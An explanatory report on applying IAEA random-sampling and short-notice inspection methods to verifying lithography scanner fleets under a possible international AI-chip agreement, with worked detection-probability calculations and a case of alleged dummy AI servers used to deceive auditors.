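# Random Sampling and Short-Notice Inspection of Large Lithography Scanner Fleets

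## What is a scanner fleet, and why would inspectors check only part of it?

A lithography scanner is a machine that shrinks an image of a circuit pattern and sweeps it across the light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer, the thin disc from which chips are later cut. Chip plants, known as fabs, repeat this step dozens of times on each wafer to build the chips layer by layer. A scanner fleet is all the scanners held by a company, a country or the parties to an agreement.

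These fleets interest arms-control researchers because scanners are a choke point for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. An international agreement to limit those chips might need inspectors to confirm that thousands of scanners are where their owners say they are and are used as declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has long faced a similar problem. It draws random samples, picks inspection dates at random and gives short notice.

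### The machines

Scanners differ mainly in the wavelength of their light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print features down to about 13 nanometres, compared with about 30 for deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The most advanced DUV machines are immersion scanners, which use 193-nanometre light and hold a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. Dry machines use the same wavelength without the water. Older types, called KrF and i-line, use longer wavelengths, and fabs use them for the coarser layers of even the newest chips.

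The capabilities of EUV and immersion machines overlap more than their resolution figures suggest. A fab can expose one layer several times on an immersion machine, shifting the pattern each time, to make features too fine for a single exposure. This takes more machine time and spoils more wafers, but an agreement that covered only EUV machines would still allow it.

Scanners limit the output of advanced chips because every wafer has to go through them many times and very few companies can build them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Its *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, lists the speed of its current standard EUV model as 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model. A machine running nonstop at that speed would make about two million wafer exposures a year. If a chip needed twenty EUV exposures per wafer (a round number for illustration),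 that would be enough for roughly 100,000 wafers. Real output is lower because machines stop for maintenance.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors use the number of lithography machines in a plant to set an upper limit on how many chips it could produce. The presence of an EUV machine also indicates what class of chip the plant could make. But a fab's capacity can grow while its number of machines stays the same, because machines can be upgraded on site, as ASML did with many EUV machines in 2025. A useful declaration would therefore have to list each scanner's model and configuration along with its serial number.

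### How many there are

Public figures cover sales better than machines in service. The *Financial performance* part of ASML's 2025 report lists 327 lithography systems sold in 2025 (48 EUV and 279 DUV), down from 418 in 2024 (44 EUV and 374 DUV). ASML (2026) reported selling another 170 in the first half of 2026, 17 of them second-hand. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines and about 130 immersion machines in 2026, with the immersion figure about the same as in 2025, according to a transcript from AllMind.

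Estimating the size of the fleet from a year's sales also requires sales from earlier years, the number of machines that owners have scrapped, and the number of DUV scanners from other makers, chiefly Nikon and Canon in Japan. China adds more uncertainty, because ASML reported that its DUV business there beat expectations in 2025 but gave no figure.

The worked examples from here on therefore assume a reference fleet of 4,000 scanners, with 20 in each of 200 fabs, to keep the arithmetic easy. At its average pace in 2024 and 2025, ASML would take a little under eleven years to sell 4,000 lithography systems. Many scanners work for longer than that, so a fleet that includes every type is probably larger than 4,000. A fleet of only EUV and immersion machines is probably smaller, because ASML sold about 180 of those in 2025 and would need more than twenty years to sell 4,000 at that rate. EUV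 machines alone must number in the hundreds, since the first one meant for high-volume manufacturing shipped only in 2018.

The figure of 200 fabs is a weaker guess, because the right number depends on which chips an agreement covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025), defines advanced chips as those from the 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing onwards. That definition covers a great many plants, and the figure of 200 assumes a similarly broad one. But the draft also notes that most AI chips come from one generation of processes at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which probably only two or three plants support. Real fabs also vary widely in size, which the assumption of twenty scanners per fab ignores.

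### Who has proposed to inspect them

No international inspectorate for chips, fabs or scanners exists. In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari were still arguing for one in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* There are only a few proposals, and most focus more on chips than on the machines that print them.

The fullest early treatment is an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023). Baker imagines an agreement under which states report their cutting-edge AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international body. At fabs, inspectors would search for unreported machines and compare the building with its declared design. They might also monitor what passes through the gates and fit instruments to the machines to record production. Baker adds that inspections should often come at short notice and at random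 times, and should rely heavily on random sampling. The appendix spells out only one sampling procedure, for chips in data centres and stores, in which inspectors name a random set of serial numbers and the operator has to produce those chips. The same procedure would work on a list of scanners. Baker offers all this to show that nuclear methods could carry over, and says explicitly that it is not a policy recommendation.

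Wasil and colleagues include fab inspections among ten verification methods. They suggest that inspectors could check a sample of chips partway through production for required governance features, but would count the machines rather than sample them.

Later work moved towards data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would have inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, with monitoring of the supply chain from the fabrication plant onwards. They prefer chips because these are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of that work suggests START, the US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty, as a model for such visits. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, also concentrate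 on computing hardware. They propose special verification equipment inside data centres and a data centre that all parties have checked and trust.

Even if chips are the better target, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers a reason to inspect scanners. A chip lasts a few years, but a country that builds up manufacturing capacity and then leaves the agreement can go on making chips for many. The draft therefore presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but requires the consensus of an executive council, initially the United States and China, for transfers of chipmaking equipment, which explicitly includes lithography. An international technical body would coordinate monitoring of the fabs, and AI chip production would halt wherever monitoring proved infeasible. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex that is not yet written, and they concede that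 the political will for any of these measures is absent today.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would give inspectors a smaller role. After comparing 33 arms control treaties, they recommend continuous remote monitoring (power-grid data, semiconductor exports, cloud use) as the main layer, with site visits prompted by anomalies or member states' requests, or scheduled routinely at the most important facilities. Their evidence is that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. That describes what past treaties chose and doesn't establish how well remote data could confirm that a particular scanner is in a particular cleanroom.

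Neither Baker nor Wasil and colleagues say how many scanners inspectors should check. Any detection probability for a scanner fleet has to be calculated by applying the IAEA's methods to assumed numbers.

### Three ways to break the rules

An owner could move a declared scanner to another site and leave an empty bay or a dummy in its place, or claim that it is being repaired. Baker identifies the end of a machine's life as a weak point, because an owner can report a scanner as scrapped and ship it elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore watch the scrapping. The legitimate second-hand trade that appears in ASML's sales figures also makes a removal easier to hide, because a missing machine might have been sold.

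An owner could also leave the scanner in place and use it to print chips that the fab doesn't report or that the agreement forbids. Finding the right serial number in the right bay would not reveal this. Inspectors would need evidence about the fab's operations, and Baker suggests using the instruments on the machines, tracking purchases of chipmaking materials, and monitoring gates for undeclared shipments.

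The owner could also hold a scanner that was never on the list, either in a concealed part of a declared fab or in a secret fab. A random sample drawn from the declaration cannot include that scanner, however large the sample. Inspectors would have to look for it using other tools, namely intelligence, suppliers' sales records, and on-demand inspections of suspect sites.

Sampling from a list is therefore a direct way to check for removal. The IAEA's sampling also covers only declared items, and the agency's history shows how much that restriction can matter.

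### What a sample can and cannot promise

The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material under agreements that go with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States declare how much material they have and where, and inspectors check those declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity (roughly, enough to make a nuclear explosive possible) from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, but the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The clean record at declared sites is encouraging but hard to interpret. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions and never carried them out, so inspectors may have deterred cheating, or states may hardly ever have attempted it. Because it is unclear which explanation is right, confidence in sampling rests mostly on arithmetic.

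The central quantity is the detection probability, which is the chance that inspectors find at least one false item when a given number of items are false. A declared item is false if it is missing, has been replaced by a dummy or differs materially from its declaration. If a fab declares 20 scanners, one is missing and an inspector picks 5 at random, the chance that the missing scanner is among the five is 25%. With two missing, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them rises to about 45%, and with five missing to about 81%. A detection probability therefore needs to be stated for a specific number of false items. The IAEA sets that number first and then calculates the sample size from it.

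Inspectors would probably check all twenty scanners in a single fab, but the effort adds up across a fleet. The IAEA measures this effort in person-days of inspection (PDI). One PDI is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours in a day. If a proper check of one scanner takes two hours, including the time to enter the cleanroom, one inspector can check four a day, and a full check of the reference fleet would take 1,000 PDI, not counting travel. Checking a random sample of 100 scanners would take only 25 days of work, but if the sample were drawn from the whole fleet, those scanners would be in about 80 different fabs. Since a visit of a few hours still counts as one PDI, the sample would require at least 80 PDI.

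Even 1,000 PDI does not look impossible next to the IAEA's workload. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The stronger objections to checking every scanner are that it could expose commercial secrets and disrupt the fabs. Baker's review of nuclear negotiations lists both concerns among the pressures that shaped inspection rules, and both would arise in a cleanroom full of proprietary processes. A full check also goes out of date soon after the inspectors leave. Spreading the same effort over several smaller visits, on dates the owner cannot predict, might be a stronger deterrent.

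According to Baker, sampling works well when a violation involves many false items and the genuine ones do not vastly outnumber them. It suits AI chips, because anyone diverting a useful quantity must take thousands. But a single scanner is a serious piece of industrial capacity. If one is missing from the reference fleet, a random sample of 100 has a 2.5% chance of including it, and if it is an EUV machine, it could be exposing up to 100,000 wafers a year somewhere else.

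## How does the IAEA decide how many items to check?

The IAEA works out how many items an owner would have to falsify to obtain enough material for a bomb, then checks enough items to have a set chance of finding at least one falsified item. In the simplest form of this method, attribute sampling, inspectors check each item in a random sample for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a fuel assembly is in its place and contains uranium. The IAEA designs its samples to catch thefts of more than one item, and they would do no better than a sample of scanners at finding one missing item among thousands.

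### From a declaration to a number of false items

Inspectors first sort the declared items into strata, which are groups of similar items, and then set a sample size for each stratum. According to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021), the items in a stratum should be physically and chemically alike and hold similar amounts of nuclear material, so large and small containers ideally go in different strata. An enrichment plant might have separate strata for cylinders of natural, enriched and depleted uranium.

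The next step is to choose the quantity that inspectors want to be able to detect. This is usually one significant quantity (SQ), which is 75 kg of uranium-235 for low enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) treats this quantity as an input set by "external considerations" rather than by the statistics. An agreement on scanners would have to choose an equivalent.

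Planners then divide the SQ by the average content of an item in the stratum and round up to get the goal number, r, the smallest number of false items that the plan is designed to detect. The calculation assumes that an owner would empty each item completely, since that keeps the number of false items as low as possible. An owner who took half of each item would have to tamper with twice as many, so inspectors would be more likely to pick one, although a crude check might pass an item that is half full.

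Planners also choose β, the chance of missing the theft that they are willing to accept, so the detection probability is 1 − β. Counting a single false item as detection minimizes the sample size. One false item could be a clerical error, so it doesn't prove theft. The manual doesn't prescribe a response. Inspectors might check the whole stratum or let the plant correct its records, but they would most likely estimate how much the discrepancy affects the plant's overall material balance.

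Once the formula gives a sample size, inspectors draw that many items at random from the declared list, with every item equally likely to be selected. The 1982 manual explains how to do this with a table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. The owner must not be able to predict the draw, or they could falsify only the items that inspectors will not check.

### The formula

Suppose a stratum contains N items, of which r are false, and inspectors check n of them. The chance that they miss every false item is:

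β = C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The denominator counts all the samples that inspectors could draw, and the numerator counts the samples that contain only genuine items. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when inspectors do not put items back after drawing them.

Another way to get the same answer is to imagine that inspectors have already picked their sample and then ask where the false items fall. The first one escapes if it is among the N − n unchecked items, which has probability (N − n)/N. The second has to be one of the N − n − 1 unchecked items that are left, out of N − 1 items in total. Continuing for all r false items gives:

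β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − r + 1)/(N − r + 1)

If r is small compared with N, all of these fractions are close to the first one, which equals 1 − n/N. Treating them as equal gives β ≈ (1 − n/N)^r, and solving for n gives the formula in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), rounded up to a whole item:

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

Each fraction after the first is slightly smaller, so the approximation overstates the chance of missing everything and gives a slightly larger sample than necessary. Krieger and Burr (2016), in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact formula needed the same number of checks or up to three fewer in every case relevant to safeguards. They still considered the exact formula appealing where samples are expensive.

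The approximation is less accurate for estimating the detection probability of a small sample that inspectors have already taken. If 5 of 10 items are false and inspectors check 4, the approximation puts the chance of missing all five at about 8%, but the exact figure is 2.4%. The 1982 manual warns about this error, which makes an inspection look less effective than it was.

### Why the number of false items matters so much

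In the approximation β ≈ (1 − n/N)^r, β depends only on the fraction of the stratum that inspectors check (n/N) and the number of false items (r). The table shows the fraction they need to check, calculated here from that approximation.

| False items (r) | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 29.3% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 12.9% | 36.9% |
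| 20 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| 75 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.0% |

For a fixed r, the number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the size of the stratum. In an opinion poll, by contrast, 1,000 respondents give about the same accuracy in a large country as in a small one. A poll estimates a share of the population, whereas inspectors are looking for a fixed number of false items, and five false items are ten times rarer among 2,000 than among 200.

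Checking a small fraction of a large stratum is enough only if the owner would have to falsify many items in it. The 1982 manual gives an example from a plant that makes low enriched uranium fuel, with 12,000 items of 20 kg of uranium each and a goal quantity of 1,500 kg. An owner would have to falsify 75 items, so checking 470 of the 12,000 (about 4%) gives a 95% chance of detection. In another example, 360 containers hold 0.375 kg of plutonium each and the goal quantity is 8 kg. An owner would have to falsify only about 21 containers, so inspectors have to check 48 of the 360 (about 13%) for the same chance of detection.

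Piepel and Brouns (1982), in *Statistical Sampling Plans for Prior Measurement Verification*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, similarly found that sampling did nearly as well as checking every container when many containers were defective and the tests were good. With poor tests, sampling compared badly unless inspectors sampled almost everything. They also found that checking containers in groups saves time spent locating them but often requires a larger sample for the same detection probability. The same trade-off would affect inspectors who had to travel between fabs.

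### A worked example with fuel assemblies

Suppose a store holds 200 fresh fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods that go into a reactor. Each contains 460 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, or about 18.4 kg of uranium-235. Dividing 75 kg by 18.4 kg gives 4.08, which rounds up to an r of 5. The sample sizes below are this report's own calculations using the IAEA's formula.

For 90% detection, β is 0.1 and the formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5)) = 73.8, so inspectors would check 74 assemblies. For 50% they would check 26, and for 20% only 9. The exact hypergeometric formula gives detection probabilities of 90.4%, 50.5% and 20.8% for these samples, and in each case one check fewer would fall just short of the target. Raising the detection probability from 20% to 50% takes 17 more checks, and raising it from 50% to 90% takes another 48.

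Those three probabilities are the IAEA's usual verification levels, which the glossary calls low, medium and high. The definition does not tie a level to a particular material or type of visit. Planners choose one before an inspection to use in the formula. After the inspection, the IAEA can also work backwards from the checks inspectors carried out to the probability they achieved. The result can be lower than planned, because the formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false item they examine.

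Repeat visits raise a 20% chance of detection if inspectors draw a new sample each time. Five independent samples at 20% each would give a 67% chance overall, provided that the false items stayed in the store throughout.

Rounding r up to 5 also overstates the plan's chance of detecting a diversion. Four assemblies hold 73.6 kg, 1.4 kg short of an SQ. An owner could empty four assemblies and take the last 1.4 kg from a fifth, which would still be 92% full and would probably pass a yes-or-no check. The 74 checks would then have about an 85% chance of finding one of the four empty assemblies. The 1982 version of the formula did not round r up and would give 87 checks. In the current system, inspectors can use some of their checks for more precise measurements, which might detect the material missing from the fifth assembly.

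### When items hold unequal amounts

The formula assumes that all items in a stratum hold the same amount of material. Jaech and Donoho, both then at the IAEA, called this assumption "generally invalid to some extent" in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (1989) and derived adjusted sample sizes for uneven strata.

*Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) models items whose contents vary randomly around the average. In the model, the owner takes an SQ by emptying as few items as possible. The value of r is therefore no longer fixed, because it depends on how much the fullest items happen to hold, and the required sample size varies with it. For this reason, the study measures the effect of variation by the average sample size, which reflects the inspectors' workload, and the average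 probability of selecting a false item, which reflects the plan's effectiveness.

Suppose that half of the 200 assemblies in the fuel store hold 22 kg of uranium-235 and the other half hold 14.8 kg, so that the average is still 18.4 kg. An owner who picks the richer assemblies needs only four, which together contain 88 kg. The 74 checks planned to give a 90% chance of detection would again give about 85%, and restoring 90% would take 88 checks under the formula.

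Sorting the assemblies into two strata requires fewer checks. With 100 assemblies in each, r is 4 for the richer ones and 6 for the others, and the formula gives 44 and 32 checks, or 76 in total. The probability of detection would then be at least 88% even if the owner took a mixture from both groups. This supports the advice of Piepel and Brouns to stratify whenever containers fall into reasonably uniform groups. They also suggest selecting items with probability proportional to their size. Either method relies on the declared contents being roughly right, because inspectors use them to sort or weight the items before measuring any.

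### Stealing a little from each stratum

An owner could also spread a theft over several strata, so that each one loses less than an SQ. The 1982 manual shows that the original formula still works well in this case. If inspectors plan every stratum for the same β, and the owner takes a share s of the goal quantity from one stratum, the chance of missing that part is β^s. The chance of missing the whole theft is the product of these terms, which is β because the shares add up to one.

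The manual illustrates this with seven strata at the uranium fuel plant, containing about 68,000 items in total. Planning for 95% detection in each stratum takes just under 1,000 checks. For three different ways of dividing a 1,500 kg theft between the strata, the overall chance of missing it stays between 4% and 5%, although the chance of missing the part taken from any single stratum is much higher.

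The manual also compares its sample sizes with those from game theory, in which the owner picks the theft that is hardest to detect and inspectors choose the plan that does best against it. The two methods give nearly the same sizes. For the two largest strata, game theory gives 479 and 477 checks, and the ordinary formula gives 470 and 475.

This guarantee weakens when planners round r up. Bevill and colleagues describe an enrichment plant where one SQ equals 1.25 cylinders of enriched uranium or 3.75 of depleted uranium, so r is 2 in one stratum and 4 in the other. An owner could take one SQ by stealing a whole enriched cylinder (0.8 SQ) and most of a depleted one (0.2 SQ), leaving one false item in each stratum. If inspectors had planned for a 90% chance of detection in each stratum, they would have only about an 82% chance of detecting the theft, even if they recognised every false cylinder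 they checked.

Bevill and colleagues also searched for the split that would be hardest to detect. They divided the possible theft from each stratum into 100 steps and tried about 810,000 combinations, allowing for instrument errors. The owner's best strategy was to take almost everything in one enriched cylinder and the rest from the depleted stratum, which gave inspectors an 11.2% chance of detecting the theft. If the owner had instead taken the whole SQ from two enriched cylinders, inspectors checking 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders would have selected at least one of those two about 17% of the time.

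The plant in this example is synthetic, although Bevill and colleagues consider it representative, and they say the example drastically simplifies how an owner would turn the material into a weapon. The 11.2% is therefore not an estimate for any real plant, but it shows that a plan can look stronger when each stratum is judged separately than it is for the plant as a whole. Bevill and colleagues also point out that a theft could span several facilities. Similarly, a scanner owner could take one machine from each of several fabs.

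### Testing the assumptions by simulation

The formulas become unwieldy when a stratum contains several kinds of false item and inspectors use several instruments. Simulating the inspection many times on a computer avoids this. *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that, in each trial, draws a random sample from a stratum containing false items, simulates the measurements and records a detection probability. The average over all trials is the estimate. The program runs 2,000 trials at a time and stops when the standard error of the estimate falls to 0.2 percentage points.

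*Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation* (Gazze, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to test the IAEA's standard assumptions. The team, which included IAEA staff, took the number of items, the number of measurements of each type and the size of the instruments' errors from typical inspection data. The simulated thefts ranged from zero to two SQ, in steps of 0.01 SQ for loose material such as powder. For solid items, the step was the smallest piece that someone could realistically remove, such as a single fuel plate or pin.

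The simulation first reproduced the results of the IAEA's existing models. Because the two methods calculate differently, this is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but both could still depend on the same wrong assumption about owners or instruments. The team therefore changed the assumptions one at a time.

They first assumed that an owner takes the same amount from every false item. When they dropped this assumption, they found "significant complexity in the effectiveness of partial defect measurements", the checks for items that are missing only some of their material. The fuel store is a simple example, because the owner there did better by emptying four assemblies and taking a little from a fifth.

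Gazze and colleagues then varied the error assumed for yes-or-no tests and replaced the usual bell curve for instrument errors with other shapes. For the second change, they had experimental data from the HM-5, a gamma-ray spectrometer that measures uranium enrichment. The experimenters removed plates one by one from research-reactor fuel elements and measured the enrichment as they went. The team ran the simulation with curves fitted to these measurements and compared the results with those from the standard model. They describe the findings as early and say the comparison gave insights that could make inspections more effective.

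An example in the paper by Annadevula and colleagues shows why the instrument can matter as much as the sample. A pond holds 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each containing 2 kg of plutonium in 96 pins, and inspectors check 100 of them. An owner who wants 8 kg could take four whole assemblies, and the sample would include at least one of them only about 15% of the time. The owner could instead take two pins from each of 192 assemblies. The sample would then almost certainly include several of these, about eight on average, but inspectors would detect the theft only if their instrument could recognise an assembly with 94 of its 96 pins left.

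## What do measurements add when an item is only partly false or well disguised?

A partly false item can pass a yes-or-no check because most of what the owner declared is still there. Measurements let inspectors find such items, and how much they help depends on how well the instrument distinguishes false items from genuine ones.

The IAEA glossary splits the detection probability into two parts. The selection probability is the chance that the sample includes at least one false item. The identification probability, called the chance of recognition from here on, is the chance that a measurement of a selected false item shows it to be false. The sample-size formula covers only the selection probability.

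### How false can an item be?

The glossary classifies defects by how much of the declared material is missing. In a gross defect, the owner has removed all or most of it. In a partial defect, some fraction remains. A bias defect is a small shortfall in an item that otherwise matches its declaration. The glossary gives no percentages for these terms, and for planning, the boundaries depend on what the available instruments can detect.

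The roughest checks give a yes or a no, such as whether a seal shows tampering or whether an item emits radiation within a certain range. The 1982 IAEA manual also counts tipping a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what the records state. It suggests assuming that tipping would expose a container holding less than half its declared amount, so an owner who knew this could take slightly under half from every container.

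Variables sampling is meant to detect items that are only partly false or well disguised. Inspectors measure a quantity on a random sample of items, for example by weighing a container and analysing a little of its contents in a laboratory, and compare each result with the declared value. They can then either judge each measurement by whether it falls within a set limit (attribute mode) or analyse all the numerical differences together (variable mode).

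### Setting the alarm limit

Attribute mode needs an alarm limit because no measurement is exact. The IAEA uses past inspections to estimate the size of measurement errors, often by comparing operators' and inspectors' values for the same items. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of an item's declared contents, and inspectors raise an alarm when a reading falls more than three standard deviations (15%) below the declaration.

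If an item is short by two standard deviations (10%), its average reading is one standard deviation inside the alarm limit. It triggers the alarm only when measurement error lowers the reading by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. The same instrument flags half of the items that are short by three standard deviations (15%) and about 84% of those short by four (20%).

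The 1982 manual uses a cruder rule for planning. It assumes that an instrument never detects a shortfall below a certain size and always detects a larger one, and it suggests setting that boundary at four standard deviations. With the three-standard-deviation limit above, inspectors would still miss about one in six items whose shortfall is exactly at the boundary. When planners are unsure where the boundary lies, the manual advises them to err on the high side, because they will then take more of the precise measurements than they need.

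### Combining selection and recognition

Suppose again that a stratum has N items, r of them false, and inspectors check n. Let p be the chance that they recognise a false item once they have selected it. Any particular false item is in the sample with probability n/N, so inspectors both select and recognise it with probability p·n/N. It escapes with probability 1 − p·n/N. Treating the r false items as independent, which is the same approximation that the sample-size formula makes, gives:

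detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − p·n/N)^r

In the fuel store with 200 assemblies, five of them emptied, a sample of 74 gives a 90% chance of detection if inspectors always recognize an emptied assembly when they check it. If the chance of recognition, p, is 50%, the chance of detection falls to 64%, and if p is 16%, it falls to 26%. More checks only partly make up for a weak instrument. With p at 16%, checking all 200 assemblies once would detect the theft only 58% of the time. If only one item is false, the chance of detection cannot exceed p, however many items inspectors check.

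An owner who takes less from each assembly has to tamper with more of them, so r and p are linked. The table applies the formula to this trade-off for a theft of 75 kg, assuming inspectors measure all 74 assemblies with the 5% instrument.

| Share taken from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Chance of recognising one | Chance of detecting the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | about 100% | 90% |
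| 20% | 21 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41 | 16% | 92% |
| 5% | 82 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 2% | 200 | 0.5% | 30% |

An owner who takes a fifth of each assembly has to alter four times as many assemblies, and the instrument still detects most of them. Taking 2% from every assembly works much better for the owner. Even the 30% in the last row overstates how much inspectors would learn, because an honest store would also set off at least one alarm in about 10% of inspections of this size.

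### Many small shortfalls

Variable mode is designed for this last kind of theft. Inspectors add up the differences between the operator's values and their own for the sampled items, then scale the total up to the whole stratum. The IAEA calls the result the D statistic. Random errors partly cancel in a sum, so a shortfall too small to detect in one assembly can be detectable across many.

For the fuel store, averaging 74 assemblies reduces the measurement error from 5% for one assembly to about 0.6%. A 2% theft from every assembly is then about 3.5 standard deviations of the average. With the limit again at three standard deviations, the chance of an alarm is roughly 69%, compared with 30% when inspectors judge the same readings one at a time. The chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing also falls, from about 10% to 0.1%.

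That calculation assumes that all the errors are random. Instruments also have systematic errors, which push every reading the same way, and repeating the measurement does not reduce them. The 75 kg is 2% of the 3,680 kg in the store, so an instrument that read 2% too high would hide the whole theft. According to the 1982 manual, planners may be unable to reach their target detection probability for this reason, and extra measurements may not be worth the effort beyond some point. Inspectors can measure reference items of known content to estimate and correct for the systematic error, but some unknown part always remains.

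### Rough checks on many items, precise checks on few

Precise measurements are slow and expensive, so the IAEA spreads a sample over two or three methods, which it calls a nested sampling plan. The plan uses as few of the most precise measurements as possible while still reaching the chosen verification level. This works because someone who steals only a little from each item must falsify many items, so a small sample is enough to include one of them.

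Suppose inspectors at the fuel store have three methods. A quick radiation check notices only when at least half of an assembly's uranium is missing. The 5% instrument notices shortfalls of 20% or more under the manual's planning rule. A slower method has an error of only 1%. For a 90% detection probability, the sample works out as follows:

- An owner who empties assemblies needs five, so inspectors check 74 in total.
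- An owner who takes just under half of each needs at least nine, so 46 of the 74 must get something better than the quick check.
- An owner who takes just under 20% of each needs at least 21, so 21 of the 46 must get the most precise method.

Inspectors would therefore use the precise method on 21 assemblies, the 5% instrument on 25 and the quick check on the remaining 28. The average of the 21 precise readings has a random error of only about 0.2%, so they also give a more precise D statistic than 74 readings at 5% would.

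The plan is still weak against the theft of four whole assemblies and 1.4 kg from a fifth. The precise method would almost certainly flag the fifth, which is about 8% short, but it covers only about one assembly in ten. The 5% instrument would flag an 8% shortfall about 7% of the time, and the quick check would never detect it. Most of the protection comes from the chance of selecting one of the four empty assemblies.

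### False alarms

Every limit also flags some genuine items. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability of a test to a small value such as 1%, but false alarms add up when inspectors apply the limit to each item separately. If they make 800 checks at a 1% false-alarm rate, they should expect about eight alarms even if every item is genuine, and the chance of getting none is about 0.03%.

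The planning rule that one false item counts as detection would then be useless on its own, because nearly every honest owner would fail. If one of the 800 items really were false and inspectors recognised it, its alarm would be one of about nine.

Inspectors could raise the limit from three standard deviations to about 4.2, which would keep the chance of any false alarm in 800 checks down to 1%. They would then flag only about 42% of the items that are short by four standard deviations, compared with 84% at the lower limit. Measuring the flagged items again is usually better. A second, independent test with the same 1% rate would clear nearly all of the eight false alarms. A false alarm caused by a recurring mistake, such as a wrong calibration or a typing error in the declaration, would remain.

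In *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation*, Stewart and Schneider describe statistical evidence as a signal to investigate the causes of a discrepancy. The investigation looks for evidence that someone diverted material or tried to conceal it. Inspectors can also use what the IAEA calls a follow-up sampling plan, an additional sample calculated after the first one turns up a defect.

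For scanners, false alarms would mostly come from paperwork errors and normal plant operations. Owners move machines, swap parts and send equipment away for repair, and any of these could produce a mismatch with the declaration. An agreement would need to set a deadline for owners to explain a mismatch. Otherwise, an owner could blame the records for every real violation that inspectors found.

### The three defects in a scanner fleet

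The IAEA's defect categories describe nuclear material, and this report extends them to scanners. A gross defect would be a scanner that is missing or replaced by a dummy. A partial defect would be a scanner stripped of key modules, such as its light source or projection lens, which the owner could use in a machine elsewhere. A bias defect would be a scanner that has exposed slightly more wafers than the owner reports.

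The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for partial defects. Half a container of uranium is still useful to a thief and still emits radiation, but a scanner without its lens cannot print anything. A test run would therefore detect a stripped machine about as reliably as it would detect a dummy. A serial number check would probably miss the stripped machine, since its frame and nameplate would be genuine.

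Small under-reporting would matter mainly at the scale of a fleet. If every owner in the reference fleet left out 2% of exposures, the unreported work would equal the full output of 80 machines. Uranium measurements have random error, but a machine can count wafers exactly, so disputes would more likely be about what to count, such as test wafers or wafers that a fab exposes again after a fault. If all the machines counted the same way, this ambiguity would act like a systematic error, which a larger sample wouldn't reduce.

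### A case of alleged dummies

A recent criminal case over AI servers shows why recognizing false items deserves as much attention as sample size. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men associated with Super Micro, an American server maker, of conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia.

According to the prosecutors' summary of the indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas at the sites where the company was supposedly storing its servers, after the real servers had gone to China. The replicas were displayed for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and some were allegedly used again for an inspection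 by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing this.

The indictment also alleges deception that did not involve the hardware. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' claims that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made the buyer appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. One defendant allegedly also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

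These remain allegations, though the contractor among the three pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Super Micro itself is not a defendant, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, which also reports the plea. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder denies the charges.

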